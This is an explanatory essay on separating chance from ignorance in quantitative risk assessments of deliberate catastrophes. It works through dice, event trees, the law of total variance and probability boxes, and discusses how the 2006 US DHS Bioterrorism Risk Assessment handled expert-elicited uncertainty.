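# Separating randomness from ignorance in risk assessments of deliberate catastrophe

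## What is the difference between randomness in outcomes and ignorance about parameters?

A risk assessment of a deliberate catastrophe, such as an act of bioterrorism or a mass-casualty attack planned with the help of an AI system, estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. One of the best-known is the US Department of Homeland Security's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006. Any such estimate is uncertain both because attacks turn out differently even under the same conditions and because nobody knows those conditions well. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic, and they have argued for decades about whether to separate them.

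Two dice illustrate the difference. The first is known to be fair, so the chance of a six is 1/6, and studying past throws cannot improve a forecast of the next one. A cheat has loaded the second in one of two ways, which are equally likely as far as anyone else can tell: it either never shows a six or shows one a third of the time. The chance of a six on the next throw is again 1/6, the average of 0 and 1/3, so the dice are equivalent for a bet on a single throw. But over 600 throws, the fair die will show about 100 sixes, give or take 20, while the loaded die will show either none or about 200. A dozen throws of the loaded die would nearly settle which way it was loaded.

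Aleatory uncertainty is chance in outcomes that would remain even if the analyst knew every parameter of the model. A parameter is a quantity that governs the chances, such as how often a die shows a six. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about a fixed quantity or fact, which more knowledge could reduce. "Aleatory" comes from the Latin for a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) treat chance as a property of the structure under study and ignorance as a property of the observer, who is "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality." *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out that more data can sharpen the estimate of how variable the outcomes are but does not reduce the variability itself.

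Most real questions involve both randomness and ignorance. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives the example of a levee. The highest water level in the coming years is a matter of chance, but the engineers also do not know how high a water level the levee can withstand, or the parameters that describe the floods. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the example of the US raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The raid's success was mainly an aleatory question, but whether he was inside was mainly an epistemic one, since he either was or was not.

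An event tree is a diagram that splits an attack into successive steps, each with several possible outcomes. The probability of each outcome is called its branch probability. A simplified tree for a biological attack might have three steps: the group obtains a pathogen (probability 0.3), grows enough of it (0.2), and releases it before the police intervene (0.5). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying along the branches, the rule in the National Academies' *Lexicon* of risk terms (2008), gives a probability of 0.03 that an attempt ends in a release. With one attempt every two years on average, that makes 0.015 releases a year. The harm from a release varies with the wind, the size of the crowd and the speed of diagnosis. The consequence distribution is the spread of possible harm given that a particular scenario happens.

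The 0.3, the 0.2, the 0.5 and the yearly rate of attempts are all parameters. Even an analyst who knew them exactly could not say whether a release would happen next year, because that depends on chance. Not knowing whether the 0.3 should be 0.03 is ignorance. There is a great deal of ignorance about the parameters for attacks, because their values often come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists.

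Analysts mostly combine the pieces with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random samples of the model's inputs, calculates the harm for each draw and collects the results into a distribution. Bailar and Bailer, in *Risk Assessment—the Mother of All Uncertainties*, complain that some scientists treat this as a method of uncertainty analysis in its own right, when it is only a means of computation. A program can use the same random number generator to draw tomorrow's wind, which is a matter of chance, and the success probability, which the experts don't know. Unless the analyst keeps the two sets of draws separate, nobody can tell from the results how much of the spread came from the wind.

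### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

The standard way of separating randomness from ignorance comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare calamity with a frequent nuisance.

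A small example from a course at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, makes their point. Darby (2014), in *Extensions to Conventional Surety Analysis*, lists five invented accident sequences, here in order of damage:

| Sequence | Frequency per year | Loss ($) | Frequency × loss ($ per year) | Frequency of this loss or greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 300 | 4.1101 |
| B | 1 | 400 | 400 | 1.1101 |
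| E | 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 0.1101 |
| D | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0101 |
| C | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying each loss in the table by its frequency and adding the results gives an expected loss of $1,870 a year. More than half of that comes from an accident expected once in ten thousand years, but the total doesn't show this. The last column, which adds up the frequencies from the bottom, keeps that information. Plotted against the loss, it forms a risk curve, which gives the frequency or probability of reaching or exceeding each level of harm.

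Risk curves had become famous through nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. He proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. His study, published in 1975, drew so much criticism that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed its executive summary, and only a later major reactor accident revived interest in the method. Harold Lewis, the physicist who led the official review, did not object to the methodology. Interviewed for *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he said that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had put the risk too high or too low, but that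 the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

Kaplan and Garrick had that criticism in mind. Whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, they wrote, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the curve already expresses confidence, the question sounds like nonsense, because it is about confidence in one's own confidence, yet there is clearly something behind it. They therefore distinguished frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a state of knowledge. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

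If we could run the same course of action a great many times and record how often each scenario occurred, we would get one definite risk curve. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst does not know which curve is right and expresses that ignorance as a probability distribution over possible curves. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". In the triplet, a distribution pᵢ(φᵢ) over the scenario's frequency φᵢ replaces the single likelihood pᵢ.

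This can be plotted as a family of risk curves. Each plausible set of parameter values gives one curve, whose shape reflects chance, and the distance between the curves reflects ignorance. Darby plots such a family for another invented case. At a damage level of 8, the yearly frequency of greater damage is below 0.012 with 5% probability, below 0.02 with 50% and below 0.035 with 95%. Averaging the frequencies at each damage level gives a single ordinary risk curve, but the original curves cannot be recovered from that average.

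The curves can be far apart even when the ignorance looks modest. Small errors in a parameter have the largest proportional effect on probabilities in the tails, where catastrophes lie. Li and colleagues give the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If all four numbers are right and both quantities follow a bell curve, the structure fails with probability 0.0027. If the engineers have misjudged only the average strength, by a tenth, the same formula gives about 0.0006 for a true average of 55 and about 0.01 for 45, roughly seventeen times the probability at 55.

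Analysts can be ignorant of more than parameters. In later guidance on nuclear risk models, the NRC treats the model itself as the description of chance and divides ignorance into uncertainty about the model's parameters, form and completeness. Kaplan and Garrick had already addressed completeness by adding a catch-all scenario, with its own probability, for everything not yet thought of. This openly acknowledges the gap, but the analyst still needs some basis for the probability.

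### The law of total variance

Statistics offers an exact way of dividing the total. Let Y be the outcome, say the number of sixes or the number of deaths, and let θ stand for the unknown parameters. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

Here Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread, E is an average, and the bar means "given". E[Var(Y|θ)], the part due to chance, is how much the outcome would vary if θ had a definite value, averaged over the plausible values of θ. Var(E[Y|θ]), the part due to ignorance, is how much the expected outcome varies across those plausible values.

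The fair die involves no ignorance, and the variance for one throw (counting a six as 1 and anything else as 0) is 5/36. For the cheat's die, the chance part is the average of the two possible variances, 0 and 2/9, which is 4/36. The ignorance part is the variance of the two possible expectations, 0 and 1/3, which is 1/36. The total is again 5/36, so a single throw gives no evidence about which die is in use. Over n throws, the chance part grows as n and the ignorance part as n², because lucky and unlucky throws partly cancel, while a wrong belief about the die shifts the expected result of every throw in the same direction. Ignorance accounts for a fifth of the variance at one throw, half at four throws and more than 99% at 600.

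The same calculation works for attacks. Suppose attempts arrive independently at a steady rate, and specialists are evenly split between a rate of one per decade and a rate of nine. The expected number of attempts per decade is five. The variance of such a process equals its rate, so chance contributes the average of 1 and 9, which is 5, and ignorance contributes 16, the variance between the two estimates. Better intelligence about the rate could in principle remove 16 of the total variance of 21. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* relies on the same fact when it averages over chance first and finds that the remaining outcome varies less, because only the ignorance term is left.

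Ignorance about a parameter can also make random events dependent on one another, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). Variance figures for single events do not show this effect. The probability of two sixes in a row is 1/36 with the fair die but 1/18 with the cheat's die, because the same unknown loading governs both throws. Similarly, if a screening programme is worse than its operators believe, it is worse against every plot, and an analyst who treats the plots as independent will underestimate the chance that several succeed.

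### Is the distinction real?

Many specialists doubt that the line between chance and ignorance is a fact about things like dice and levees. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen say it depends on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. A coin toss is random in a model that contains only heads and tails, but if the model includes the coin's speed and spin, the same uncertainty becomes ignorance of their values. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from their work that the two kinds are clearly distinguishable only inside a given model.

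In earthquake research, *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* defines aleatory variability as the variability from effects that the model leaves out. Under this definition, a cruder model has more randomness and less ignorance, even though the ground moves in the same way.

Strict Bayesians go further and treat every probability as a degree of belief. On this view, even the 1/6 for the fair die expresses ignorance, since someone who knew the exact motion of the throw could predict the face. The *Lexicon* classifies the die's probability as aleatory, though it concedes that the fall is predictable in principle. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* attributes to the Bayesian school the claim that a single probability distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin. The committee behind the *Lexicon* took a similar position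 for practical purposes, arguing that policy requires all uncertainty to end up as probabilities, however the philosophical question is settled.

Darby objects that a single probability hides the difference between a coin of completely unknown bias and a coin known to be fair, since both get a 50% chance of heads. He prefers lower and upper bounds on the probability, which are 0 and 1 for the unknown coin. He is right about the single number, but his objection applies less to a distribution over the coin's possible biases, which is what Kaplan and Garrick would draw. That distribution is wide for the unknown coin and concentrated at 50% for the fair one. Kaplan and Garrick were close to the Bayesians, in that they treated probability as a state of knowledge and updated it with Bayes' theorem, but they still wanted the family of curves. So one can believe that all probability is about knowledge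 without averaging everything together.

Recent work in machine learning also challenges the definitions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way division, as that field uses it, contradicts itself. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a specific failure, using a case in which a hidden two-way switch fully determines the outcome but the data an analyst can collect in the ordinary way contain no information about the switch. One usual definition, based on how much the outcome depends on the unknown, counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic. Another, which counts as epistemic whatever disappears with more data, counts none of it, even though one observation of a different kind would remove it entirely. Security plausibly has similar cases. Decades of attack statistics may not show whether a group already has a viable pathogen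 in a freezer, but one informant could settle the question. "Reducible" therefore has to mean reducible by some possible observation, even if it is not the kind the analyst already collects.

None of this makes the distinction useless. Once an analyst has fixed a model, the line inside it is fixed too, and it separates the uncertainties that research might shrink from those that people will have to live with or engineer around. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the case of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. If officials do not know how often it does so, they can test it. If they know the rate well and the trouble is that an alarm might be false on the day, testing will not help much, and the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent second one. Those are different purchases. (More information can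 also widen the uncertainty, by exposing something that nobody had considered.)

An analyst who separates randomness from ignorance has to say where the line between them is and why. A comparison between two assessments means little if one treats attackers' skill as random variation between groups and the other treats it as a single unknown number. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, a paper from the University of Waterloo, warns that readers may also misinterpret the upper and lower bounds that separation produces. If a decision would be the same under either classification, there is little reason to argue about which one to use.

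### Why deliberate catastrophes are a hard case

Reactor engineers had pumps and valves to count, but the 2023 National Academies committee judged past cases of nuclear terrorism too rare to provide much direct evidence for estimating a probability. A record without attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Darby notes that finding no defects in a sample of 22 components supports only the conclusion, at 90% confidence, that fewer than a tenth of the whole stock are defective. By the same arithmetic, a country with a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic attack every year would still have about a one-in-ten chance of going 22 years without one.

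With so little to count, the parameters come from judgement, and the same committee observes that for some of these risks information from experts is often all there is. Competent experts can disagree widely. Bailar and Bailer describe four assessments of Tris, a flame retardant in children's sleepwear, by investigators who used the same databases, were in frequent contact and made their assessments within about three weeks of one another. Their estimates of added kidney cancers per million children were 17,000, 180, 52 and "at least 7". The disagreement did not affect the decision, because US regulators considered even the lowest estimate too high and banned Tris. Bailar and Bailer conclude that in chemical risk assessment, uncertainty of this non-random kind far outweighs the contribution of randomness. The same is probably true of bioterrorism, since the Tris assessments at least had animal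 studies to draw on.

The probability that a terrorist group chooses a given pathogen or target may change once the defender has estimated it and acted on the estimate by closing off one route. A die's loading, by contrast, is fixed, so a gambler can learn it by throwing the die. The committee lists adversaries' adaptive responses among the things an assessment has to account for. It is disputed whether an attacker's choice belongs under chance or under ignorance at all.

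## What does a single combined distribution hide?

A combined distribution is the single distribution of harm that an analyst gets by averaging over both chance and ignorance. The averaging is harmless for one event considered once, as with the two dice on a single throw. It causes problems when someone applies the distribution to a longer period, revises it after new evidence, or asks what it would take to narrow it.

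An invented example makes these losses easy to calculate. In world A, analysts know that the probability of a successful attack is 1% in any year. In world B, they know only that it has one of two values. They give a probability of 0.9 to the low value, 0.1% a year, and a probability of 0.1 to the high value, 9.1% a year. Perhaps the high value applies if a capable group exists and the low value if none does. The probability of an attack next year in world B is then

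0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

so an assessment that gave only next year's probability would look the same in both worlds. Suppose also that there is at most one attack a year, that the true yearly probability never changes, and that nobody reacts to an attack: defenders do not tighten security, and other groups do not imitate it. That is unrealistic, but it means that any change in the estimate comes from learning alone.

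| Probability of | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| An attack next year | 1% | 1% |
| At least one attack in ten years | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| Two or more attacks in ten years | 0.43% | 2.3% |
| An attack next year, after one in year one | 1% | 8.3% |
| An attack next year, after ten quiet years | 1% | 0.5% |

No bioterrorism analyst is in world A, because nobody knows the yearly probability that well. But a reader who sees only "1% a year" will probably calculate as if the analysts were in world A.

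### Clusters of attacks

In world A, the probability of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. In world B, one has to calculate this probability for each possible value and then average the results. It is 1.0% if the low value is true and 61% if the high value is true, which gives 7.0% when weighted by 0.9 and 0.1. To get the probability of two or more attacks, one also subtracts the probability of exactly one, which is 10 × p × (1 − p)⁹ for a yearly probability p. The probability of two or more is 0.43% in world A. In world B, it is 23% under the high value and almost zero under the low one, which averages to 2.3% with the same weights.

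The expected number of attacks in a decade is 0.1 in both worlds. World B has more decades with no attacks and more with several. Among decades with at least one attack, about 4% have more than one in world A, compared with about a third in world B.

The attacks in the example cluster as sixes from the loaded die do, because a single unknown fact affects the chance every time. Here that fact is whether a capable group exists; no attack causes another. An analyst who applied the 1% to each year independently would overstate the chance of at least one attack in the decade by about a third and understate the chance of several by a factor of five. Understating the chance of several attacks is the more serious error for a health ministry that has stockpiled enough antibiotics for only one.

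Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, illustrates the problem from the perspective of environmental risk analysis. Two quantities vary at random, with medians of 2 and 5, and the analyst knows both distributions exactly. In a standard Monte Carlo run, which assumes that the two are independent, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of draws. But if the analyst does not know how the quantities are related, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 25%. More draws would make the 6.5% more precise but would not narrow that range. Ferson complains that many analysts assume independence throughout, often without saying so.

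### Learning from an attack, or from its absence

Suppose an attack happens in year one. In world A it was bad luck, and the probability for year two is still 1%. In world B the attack is evidence about which value is true, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight:

P(high value | attack) = (0.1 × 0.091) / (0.1 × 0.091 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.0091 / 0.0100 = 0.91

The analysts first gave the high value a probability of 0.1 and now give it 0.91. The probability of an attack next year is therefore 0.91 × 9.1% + 0.09 × 0.1%, or about 8.3%.

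Quiet years count as evidence too, though each counts for much less. Ten of them in a row have a probability of 0.909¹⁰, or 0.385, under the high value and 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, under the low one. So

P(high value | ten quiet years) = (0.1 × 0.385) / (0.1 × 0.385 + 0.9 × 0.990) = 0.041

and the probability of an attack in the eleventh year is about 0.5%. Ten quiet years have halved the estimate, whereas a single attack multiplied it by eight.

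*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, a 2021 paper on engineering models, calls this kind of calculation epistemic updating. New data change the beliefs about the parameter but not the probabilities of outcomes given the parameter. Someone who has only the combined 1% can't make this update, because that figure doesn't show the beliefs about the parameter separately.

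A short formula gives the size of what is missing. Let m be the average of the analysts' beliefs about the yearly probability and v the variance of those beliefs. Under the same assumptions, the probability of an attack in the year after an attack is

m + v/m

In world A, v is zero and the answer stays at 1%. In world B, v is 0.000729, so v/m is 7.3 percentage points and the answer is 8.3%. In a more extreme case, analysts might believe there is a 99% chance that attacks are impossible and a 1% chance that one is certain every year. They too would report 1% for next year, but after one attack they would have to report 100%. A published figure of 1% could therefore be revised to anything from 1% to 100% after one attack, depending on a variance that it leaves out.

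A real attack would probably change the underlying probability of another, as well as an analyst's estimate of it. Governments would spend money on defence, and the attackers might be dead or in prison, or have inspired imitators. An analyst who has kept randomness and ignorance separate can model these changes and also update their estimate of how high the probability already was. One who has averaged over the ignorance to get a single probability can raise it after an attack only by assuming that the world has become more dangerous, when it may have been that dangerous all along.

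### Whether research could narrow the range

No study could improve on the 1% in world A, but a perfect investigation in world B would replace it with either 0.1% or 9.1%, and those figures would justify very different budgets. A reader who has only the average cannot tell which world the analysts are in, and so does not know whether to pay for the investigation.

The overall spread of outcomes does not help the reader much either, because the variance in the number of attacks next year is identical in the two worlds. In world B, by the law of total variance, ignorance accounts for only 7% of that variance but 44% of the variance over ten years. Someone who looked only at a single year would conclude that research into the attackers was hardly worth doing.

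Environmental regulators face this choice routinely. *An Introductory Guide to Uncertainty Analysis in Environmental and Health Risk Assessment* (Hoffman and Hammonds, 1992), written for people assessing contaminated sites in the US, ties the decision to the analyst's confidence about the true risk. A site probably needs cleaning up if the 5% lower confidence limit is above the regulatory standard, and probably does not if the 95% upper limit is below it. If the upper limit is above the standard but the middle estimate is below it, the guide recommends studying the parameters that contribute most to the uncertainty.

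Suppose a government in the invented example wanted to act only if the yearly probability exceeded 2%. Under this rule, it would do nothing in world A. It would investigate in world B, because the middle estimate there is 0.1% but the upper limit is 9.1%. If it had only the 1% figure, it could not apply the rule.

In another case from the guide, leaving out ignorance reversed the ranking of two risks. People took in methyl mercury by eating fish from a lake, and the surrounding soil contained inorganic mercury. Regulators compare such exposures with a hazard index, the intake divided by a reference dose, and a clean-up may be needed if the value is above 1. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard method, which uses one number for each input, gave 2.33 for the soil and 0.94 for the fish. When Hoffman and Hammonds put ranges on the inputs and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, the 95%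 upper limits were 0.72 for the soil and 1.20 for the fish, making the fish the greater concern. They attribute the reversal mainly to the reference dose for inorganic mercury, because its plausible range covered a factor of 100 and the standard calculation had used the most cautious end.

Hoffman and Hammonds estimated the risk to a single, maximally exposed person, so every range in the mercury case represents ignorance about a fixed quantity. The case is evidence against using single numbers, but it does not show what happens when an analyst mixes ignorance with chance, which they covered in a different example.

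### What a 95th percentile is a percentile of

Risk assessments often report a 95th percentile, the value that a quantity has a 95% probability of not exceeding. If an assessment of a biological attack gives a 95th percentile of 10,000 deaths, this could mean that 95 out of 100 such attacks would kill no more than 10,000 people, or that the analysts are 95% sure that the average attack would kill no more than 10,000. The percentile has neither meaning if the analysts have combined chance and ignorance in one distribution.

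*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments* (Hoffman and Hammonds, 1994) argues that analysts must first define exactly what they are estimating. If it is a fixed but unknown value, such as the dose one particular person received, the analyst draws values from distributions that represent degrees of belief, and the spread of results shows how confident the analyst is about the true dose. If it is an unknown distribution, such as the spread of doses across a population, the simulation has to produce many alternative distributions, any of which might be the true one.

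Their 1992 guide gives an illustrative case in which they drew 59 sets of values for the fixed but unknown quantities. Each set produced a complete distribution of doses across the exposed population. From these they could state with 90% confidence that the dose at the 95th percentile of the population lay between 8 and 37. The percentile describes variation among people, while the confidence level reflects the limits of the analysts' knowledge. Pooling all 59 distributions would have given a single 95th percentile, with no indication that the range of plausible values was more than fourfold.

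The 1994 paper adds that the analyst can also start from a given dose and state confidence about the share of the population below it. This is often more useful when a policy sets a legal limit. Which inputs matter most depends on the percentile or dose being examined. A parameter that hardly affects the result for the typical person may dominate it for the most exposed.

In World B, the combined distribution gives a 95th percentile for the number of attacks in ten years that the analysts know is wrong, whether the low or the high value is true. If the low value is true, the 95th percentile is zero, because 99% of decades have no attack. If the high value is true, it is three. The combined distribution puts it at one, because it gives a 93% chance of no attack and a nearly 98% chance of at most one.

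The 1% has the same defect if it is read as a description of the world, because the true yearly probability in world B is certainly not 1%. Ferson reports that risk analysts disagree about such averages when the alternatives are rival scientific models. Some weight each model's results by the evidence for it, while others think it makes no sense to average the results of theories that cannot both be true.

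### Does a distribution overstate what the analysts know?

The calculations so far assumed that the analysts in world B could assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two values. When analysts can't do this, which is often, they usually choose a range and assume that every value in it is equally likely, which gives a uniform distribution. The idea goes back to Laplace. Under its modern generalisation, the principle of maximum entropy, analysts consider all the distributions that fit what they know and choose the one that adds the least further information.

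Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, reject this. They argue that probability theory suits variability, but that ignorance needs interval analysis, which calculates only with the lowest and highest possible values. They also criticise more elaborate simulations that keep ignorance and variability in separate layers, because these often need assumptions that nobody can justify.

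In his own paper of the same year, Ferson restates their case with numbers. He asked subscribers to a risk-analysis mailing list to multiply two quantities, knowing only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Of the 55 people who replied, about two-thirds gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, mostly a simulation with two uniform distributions. The simulated products also lie between 0.06 and 0.2, but they bunch in the middle. Values above 0.18 make up a seventh of the interval, yet the simulation gives them a probability of less than 3%, which nothing in the question justifies. If the two quantities were branch probabilities in an event tree, the analyst would have treated the worst cases as very unlikely without any evidence that they were.

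Another of his problems mixes ignorance with chance. The first quantity is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3. The second varies at random around a median of 5, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of its mean. If the analyst assumes a uniform distribution for the first quantity, the product is below 1 about 15% of the time. But if the first quantity is 0.2, the product is below 1 half the time, and if it is 0.3, only about 2% of the time. The 15% is an average over possible values of the first quantity that the analyst has no grounds for weighting.

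The bunching gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With ten independent uniform inputs, the chance that a random draw puts all ten in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion, so a simulation would almost never show that combination. In engineering reliability, Faes (2025) found that random sampling from intervals dramatically underestimates the worst case and takes an unreasonable amount of computing time.

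Even the choice of which quantity to make uniform affects the estimate. Suppose that experts will say only that the yearly probability of an attack is between 0.1% and 10%. A uniform distribution over that range averages about 5%. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of the probability, which treats each tenfold step as equally likely, averages about 2%. Hoffman and Hammonds advise using the ordinary scale when the range covers less than a factor of ten and a logarithmic one when it covers more. The advice is sensible, but here it more than halves the estimate without any new information about attackers. They also found that if an input's mean and variance stay the same, the exact shape of its distribution has little effect on the mean and variance of the result. This finding is less reassuring for catastrophes, which depend on the tails, and it does not apply when the choice of shape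 changes the mean.

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, say the error confuses knowing that possibilities are equally likely with not knowing how likely they are. If an analyst knows only the minimum and maximum, infinitely many distributions are possible between those limits, and the uniform is just one of them. They propose carrying bounds on the distribution through the whole calculation instead of choosing one distribution. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, call these bounds a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose the unknown distribution. The curves coincide where the analyst knows the distribution exactly and are further apart where the analyst knows less.

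Wide bounds on the inputs can still give an answer narrow enough to be useful. In one example, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya added four quantities, most of which they specified only loosely. The mean of the sum had to lie between 1.4 and 2.3, and they remarked on how little uncertainty there was in the result. But extreme values could be much more probable than the maximum-entropy calculation implied.

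### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that a uniform distribution describes what somebody believes, not how a quantity varies, and that two people with different information can properly hold different beliefs. Ferson gives their example of a horse race in which most spectators think an outsider is unlikely to win, but the person who fixed the race has good reason to disagree. In their paper, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya do not dispute that the maximum-entropy choice is the best way to express ignorance in a single distribution, but they object that any single distribution expresses it incompletely.

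Strict Bayesians also deny that averaging destroys information, provided the analyst averages over whole sequences of years. In world B, the combined probability of attacks in both of the next two years is 0.083%. Dividing this by the 1% probability of an attack in the first year gives 8.3%, the same answer as the Bayes calculation, without using the two possible values. The combined probabilities of every sequence of years would therefore contain both the clustering and the updating. Ferson reports the philosopher Henry Kyburg's argument that this view of probability makes a separate layer for ignorance unnecessary. The argument is correct for someone who has all these probabilities, but readers of a risk assessment generally get figures for one year or one attack and can't reconstruct the rest.

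*On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) takes a more moderate Bayesian position. It accepts that averaging a forecast over an unknown parameter mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, which can cause confusion. It also accepts that intervals keep the two visibly apart and don't require the analyst to choose a starting distribution. But an analyst can use probability for both kinds and still report them separately, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their family of curves.

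Intervals have drawbacks too. If the analysts in world B discard their weights and keep only the bounds, the probability of at least one attack in ten years is between 1% and 61%. Evidence also doesn't change the bounds as long as the analysts rule out neither 0.1% nor 9.1%. Their range for next year is the same after an attack as before it, even though the attack was 91 times as likely under the high value. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya acknowledge the underlying limitation, which is that their method cannot represent the truth as more likely to lie in one part of the range than in another.

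More fundamentally, Ferson sees no reason why a regulator's risk estimate should depend on what one analyst happens to believe, and he calls the result "a formal calculation of suspicions". The worry is fair for bioterrorism, where experts supply most of the numbers. But his alternative requires probabilities to be frequencies of repeatable events, and he admits that most specialists in probability have abandoned that interpretation. It is especially hard to apply to a kind of attack that has happened rarely or never. His criticism of the uniform distribution is stronger than his alternative, because it relies only on the observation that choosing a distribution's shape for convenience can change the answer.

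Some analysts did apply the remedy to terrorism. In *Evaluation of Risk from Acts of Terrorism*, Darby (2006) developed a method at Sandia for assessing the security of nuclear storage sites. The method multiplies the frequency of attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds and the consequences if it does. Darby uses belief, which measures the evidence for a proposition, as the lower bound and plausibility, which measures the lack of evidence against it, as the upper bound. He considers the bounds most necessary for the frequency of attacks, where ignorance is greatest, and allows ordinary probabilities for success and consequences when enough information supports them.

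## How did the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment treat the two?

In April 2004 President George W. Bush directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to produce regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. According to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA) in January 2006 and published the report that October. Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio, built and ran the model.

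The officials who would use the assessment wanted biological agents sorted into groups by risk, so DHS ranked 28 bacteria, viruses and toxins, mainly by expected deaths. The numerical results are classified. Most of what is public about the method comes from a dispute between the National Research Council committee that reviewed the BTRA and also compiled the *Lexicon*, and DHS, which answered the committee in 2008 and attached several hundred pages of slides, emails and technical notes. They agree on most of the calculation but describe its main chart differently.

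### The event tree

The BTRA adapted the event trees of nuclear risk studies. Its tree had 17 stages in six phases: selection of the agent, target and means of dissemination; acquisition; production and processing; transport and storage; attack; and response. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* counts 12 stages where attackers decide the outcome and five where defenders have a chance to stop or detect the attack. The BTRA modeled the outcomes of all 17 stages as random, including the attackers' decisions.

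The first stage of the tree was the rate of attempts by each of four kinds of group, from international terrorist organisations to lone individuals, which Battelle based on historical data and intelligence. Every later stage split the tree further, and Battelle's slides in the attachments from DHS (2008) show more than 35 million paths for anthrax alone. About 870,000 remained after Battelle set aside the interdicted attacks and the paths with a value of zero. The committee reports that a typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and might end in tens of thousands of deaths or more.

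### From experts' judgements to 500 sets of parameters

Battelle treated the branch probabilities as unknown and gave each a distribution instead of a single value. These distributions, more than 3,000 in all, represented ignorance about what terrorists could do and were likely to do.

The original plan was to treat the attackers' decision as a series of yes-or-no choices. Experts would be asked how likely the attackers were to choose the first option, how likely they were to choose the second if they rejected the first, and so on. Experts would answer each question with a range, and Battelle would treat its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Experts found these conditional questions hard to think about, so Battelle let them give probabilities for all the options at once and converted the answers into two-way splits itself.

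Suppose that three options have average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first split, between the first option and the other two, has an average of 0.5. The second split, between the two remaining options, has an average of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the computer draws 0.4 for the first split and 0.7 for the second, the first option gets a probability of 0.4, the second gets 70% of the remaining 0.6, or 0.42, and the third gets the other 0.18. The three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the computer draws.

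Experts supplied the averages of the distributions but mostly not their widths. Only the experts Battelle consulted internally gave ranges, and only sometimes. DHS acknowledges that it rarely had enough information to set the variances from expert input. Where it lacked a range, it chose the largest variance that still gave the distribution a single peak, to err towards too much uncertainty. The widest such beta distribution with an average of 10% has its 5th percentile at about 0.6% and its 95th at about 28%. With an average of 50%, it is the uniform distribution that Ferson objected to.

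DHS later described the distributions from intelligence analysts and other experts as typically quite wide and said it had a duty to report this uncertainty. But by its own account, much of the width must have come from a default rule. Although the rule is cautious, it would assign two experts the same distribution if they gave the same average and no range, even if one was nearly certain and the other was guessing.

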